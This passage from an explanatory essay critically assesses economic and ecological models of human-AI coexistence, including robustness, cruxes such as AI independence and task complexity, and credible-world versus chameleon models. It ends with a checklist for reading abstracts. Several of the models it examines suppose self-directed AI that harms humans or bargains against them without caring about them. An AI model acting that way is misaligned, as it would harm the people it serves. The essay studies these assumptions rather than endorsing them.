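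Levins replied that his essay described model building as a process within a larger scientific investigation. On this view, researchers still need evidence, and robustness analysis helps them decide where to look for it. If a result survives changes to some assumptions, they can concentrate on testing the rest.

It can be hard to count independent models. Lotka and Volterra reached the same two-species equations separately, but this produced only one model. Volterra (1928) acknowledged in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* that Lotka had already analysed the two-species case by other methods. Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, argues that even the variants behind the Volterra principle are better seen as one general model than as several independent ones.

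Houkes and Vaesen argue that robustness analysis may have little or no value in evaluating some models. Their case study is the use of Lotka-Volterra equations to describe the spread of technologies, which is close to their use for humans and AI. Ecologists can watch predators eat prey, but if nobody has shown that AI and human incomes interact as the equations assume, trying many versions of the equations does not provide that evidence.

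### How independent are three human-AI models?

Korinek, Mohseni, and Lo and Zhao all connect the human position to what AI still needs from humans, although they use different mathematics:

| | Korinek | Mohseni | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | production with a fixed factor | bargaining | selection under shared failures |
| What AI may need | essential human labour | labour, institutions and infrastructure | repair after failures |
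| What else can protect humans | owning the fixed factor, or living on factors that machines do not value | the ability to impose costs, or an AI that cares about them | rewards for helpful AI in normal times |

The agreement is weaker than the table suggests, because the models share at least three assumptions:

- **AI that acts for itself harms humans.** Korinek and Mohseni derive the harm from competition for limited resources. Lo and Zhao assume it directly.
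- **AI's ability to manage without humans comes from outside the model.** Korinek raises machine productivity, and Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability. Lo and Zhao let AI invest in self-repair, but take the productivity of that investment as given.
- **Institutions do not develop within the model.** Korinek sets ownership from outside, Mohseni treats institutions as a way to impose costs on AI, and Lo and Zhao take penalties and rewards as given.

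Removing the assumed harm reverses all three conclusions. In Korinek's model, humans can persist if machines have no use for the fixed factors that human consumption requires. In Mohseni's model, humans who lose nothing when bargaining fails are at least as well off as before AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population would grow at any aligned share if self-directed AI did no harm. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that an independent AI would harm humans.

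The two 2026 papers also cite the same work on mutualism in biology and some of the same warnings about AI. Lo and Zhao used Claude and ChatGPT to check and extend their model and to search the literature, and Mohseni used Claude for literature review, mathematical analysis and drafting. These common sources and tools make the papers' shared starting points less surprising, but they don't make any proof less valid.

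There is better support for the narrower conclusion that dependence gives humans leverage only if they can withhold what AI needs. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans must withhold repair from self-directed systems. In Mohseni's, they must prevent the AI from buying the same input from someone else. Biologists have described the same requirement in mutualisms, where one species can limit exploitation by withholding something its partner needs.

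### Extracting a crux

An assumption or quantity is a crux if changing one's mind about it would change the conclusion. To find one, a modeller can write down the condition for the outcome, remove whatever cancels out, and check whether plausible values of the remaining terms fall on both sides of the threshold.

**AI independence.** Mohseni's condition, used earlier to compare humans with horses, determines whether trade can protect humans from an AI that does not care about them. If humans cannot harm the AI, the condition is that the AI's independence plus the share of resources humans need must be below 1. If humans need a quarter of resources, independence must be below 0.75, so someone who expects 0.6 and someone who expects 0.9 will disagree about whether trade can protect humans. Capability does not appear in the condition because it multiplies both what the AI gains from human help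 and what it could produce alone. Whether AI becomes ten or a thousand times more capable matters here only if greater capability also makes it more independent.

**Satiable goals.** Mohseni solved the model with and without insatiable goals. Humans needed no alignment equally often in both versions, but the amount of alignment they needed otherwise differed. Satiability is therefore a crux for whether alignment must be nearly perfect, but not for whether humans need any.

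**The tail of hard tasks.** *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, the ability to do every task that humans can. The paper ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do all tasks below a limit that rises exponentially. The tasks are complements, so output depends heavily on whichever ones are in short supply.

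Automation makes the economy more productive but crowds workers into fewer tasks. Wages stay above the return on capital only while capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. If 90% of tasks are automated, this requires more than nine units of capital per worker. Otherwise people and machines compete for the same tasks, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

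If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for humans, but wages keep rising only if those tasks disappear slowly enough. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the critical rate is 18% a year:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
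|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after wages fall to the return on capital |

At automation rates up to 9%, faster automation raises wage growth because capital is plentiful. Above 9%, capital may not grow fast enough to keep up. If it falls behind permanently, the wage drops from 1.40 at the start of the simulations to 0.50, a loss of 64%. In this version of the model, an endless supply of hard tasks is therefore necessary but not sufficient for wages to keep rising.

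There are arguments for both kinds of tail. The human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests an upper limit on the complexity of the tasks people can do. But a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing, so wage growth would then depend on political decisions rather than on what machines can do.

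A fixed factor, such as minerals, can matter more than this crux. Korinek and Suh prove that if production needs a fixed factor and the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if the tail of complex tasks is endless. Their simulation assumes that the fixed factor receives 10% of income, that 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and that there is no technical progress apart from automation. Wages peak after about ten years and have fallen to the return on capital after 25. People who disagree about the future of wages may therefore need to discuss whether minerals and energy will limit production before they discuss the complexity of human work.

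A collapse in wages need not make people poorer. Korinek and Suh assume that a single representative household owns all the capital, so it receives the income from output that grows by 18% a year after the collapse. The crux for most people's incomes is therefore who owns the machines, which the model leaves out.

### What a forecast would need

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts" because several inputs are hard to estimate: the risk of shared failures, how accurately humans identify helpful systems, how well AI can repair itself, and how AI affects human population growth. A forecast would need a current value for each input, a prediction of how it will change, and probabilities for the errors in both.

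Even a single input could take too long to measure. Suppose helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, humans identify helpful systems perfectly, AI cannot repair itself, and the required aligned share is 0.3. Selection then favours enough alignment only if failures occur in more than 3% of AI generations. If a generation lasts six months, fifty years of records would contain about two failures at a true rate of 2% and four at a rate of 4%. But there is a 32% chance of three or more failures at the 2% rate, and a 23% chance of two or fewer at the 4% rate. An estimate based on fifty years of records could therefore easily fall on the wrong side of the 3% threshold.

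Engineers could learn more quickly by studying partial failures and checking how many AI systems rely on the same software, chips and power supplies, evidence that more simulations would not replace.

### Credible worlds and chameleons

Economists disagree about how much people can learn about the real world from a model with false assumptions. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden defends such models as descriptions of imaginary worlds. If an imaginary world is coherent and its causes resemble familiar ones, a reader may infer that something similar could happen in reality, just as they might infer something about one city from several others. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, where counters move if too few of their neighbours are like them. This rule resembles real behaviour, since people choose where to live partly by who their neighbours are. In the model, even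 mild preferences for similar neighbours can produce sharp segregation.

Lo and Zhao's world is credible in some respects, since a single fault can disable every copy of an AI model and engineers must choose what to restore first. It is less credible that the human population would respond to the aligned share for centuries while everything else stayed fixed. On Sugden's view, their model therefore supports the hedging mechanism more strongly than the threshold for human survival.

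Paul Pfleiderer is more suspicious in *Chameleons* (2020), arguing that a modeller with enough freedom to choose assumptions can produce almost any result. He calls a model a chameleon when people offer it as a guide to policy but defend it as only a model when someone questions its assumptions. He proposes checking a model's assumptions against what is already known before applying its conclusions to the real world.

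In the predator-prey model of jobs, for example, the prediction of a good future for workers depends on the assumption that AI decays without jobs. Anyone who defends this assumption as a harmless simplification has to give up the prediction.

Lo and Zhao also give policy advice despite their disclaimer. They call for institutions that can evaluate AI systems and reward the helpful ones while humans can still shape how AI evolves. The advice to reward helpful systems depends only on the direction of an effect, since more accurate rewards never reduce alignment in their model. The urgency also depends on how fast AI is becoming independent, which the model does not estimate.

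Sugden's test and Pfleiderer's can give different answers. The story of Easter Island's collapse counted as a credible world because it was coherent and its causes were familiar, but checking its assumptions about farming and population would have cast doubt on it. A model can also be useful without passing either test. Hosni and Vulpiani quote an imaginary dialogue by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi in which Archimedes defends crude models because building one forces people to define their terms and separate important factors from minor ones.

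### A checklist for reading an abstract

Mohseni's abstract states that the hope for lasting mutualism fails as AI capability grows. The theorems show that humans need either leverage over the AI or an AI that cares about them. That leverage shrinks as capability grows is an assumption, as Mohseni's conclusion acknowledges. A reader can compare any abstract with the paper's assumptions in the same way:

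| In the abstract | What to check in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "can", "causes", "depends on" or "will" | whether the evidence supports that kind of claim | one consistent case supports "can", but not "will" |
| "coexistence", "collapse" or "displacement" | the definition, the baseline and the date | wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model while total income grows |
| "as AI becomes more capable" | what else the author assumes will change | Mohseni assumes that independence rises too |
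| AI helps or harms humans | whether the author derived the effect or assumed it | Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI does harm |
| "humans" or "AI" | who owns the resources, and who can act alone | landowners can gain in Korinek's model while wages fall |
| "tipping point" | whether the printed equations have one, and whether it survives other curves | the equations of Wu and colleagues have none |
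| a percentage of outcomes | whether it is a probability or a share of the author's chosen cases | humans survive in 2.4% of draws with one set of ranges and 99.7% with another |
| "robust" | whether the author varied the numbers, the equations or the kind of model | with crowding, jobs rise relative to AI but fall in number |
| "fits the data" | whether a simpler model fits as well, and whether the model predicted anything new | constant growth fits Chinese investment better than Wang and Hu's equation |
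| a policy recommendation | which assumption would reverse it if it were false | rewards for helpful AI fail if humans cannot identify it |
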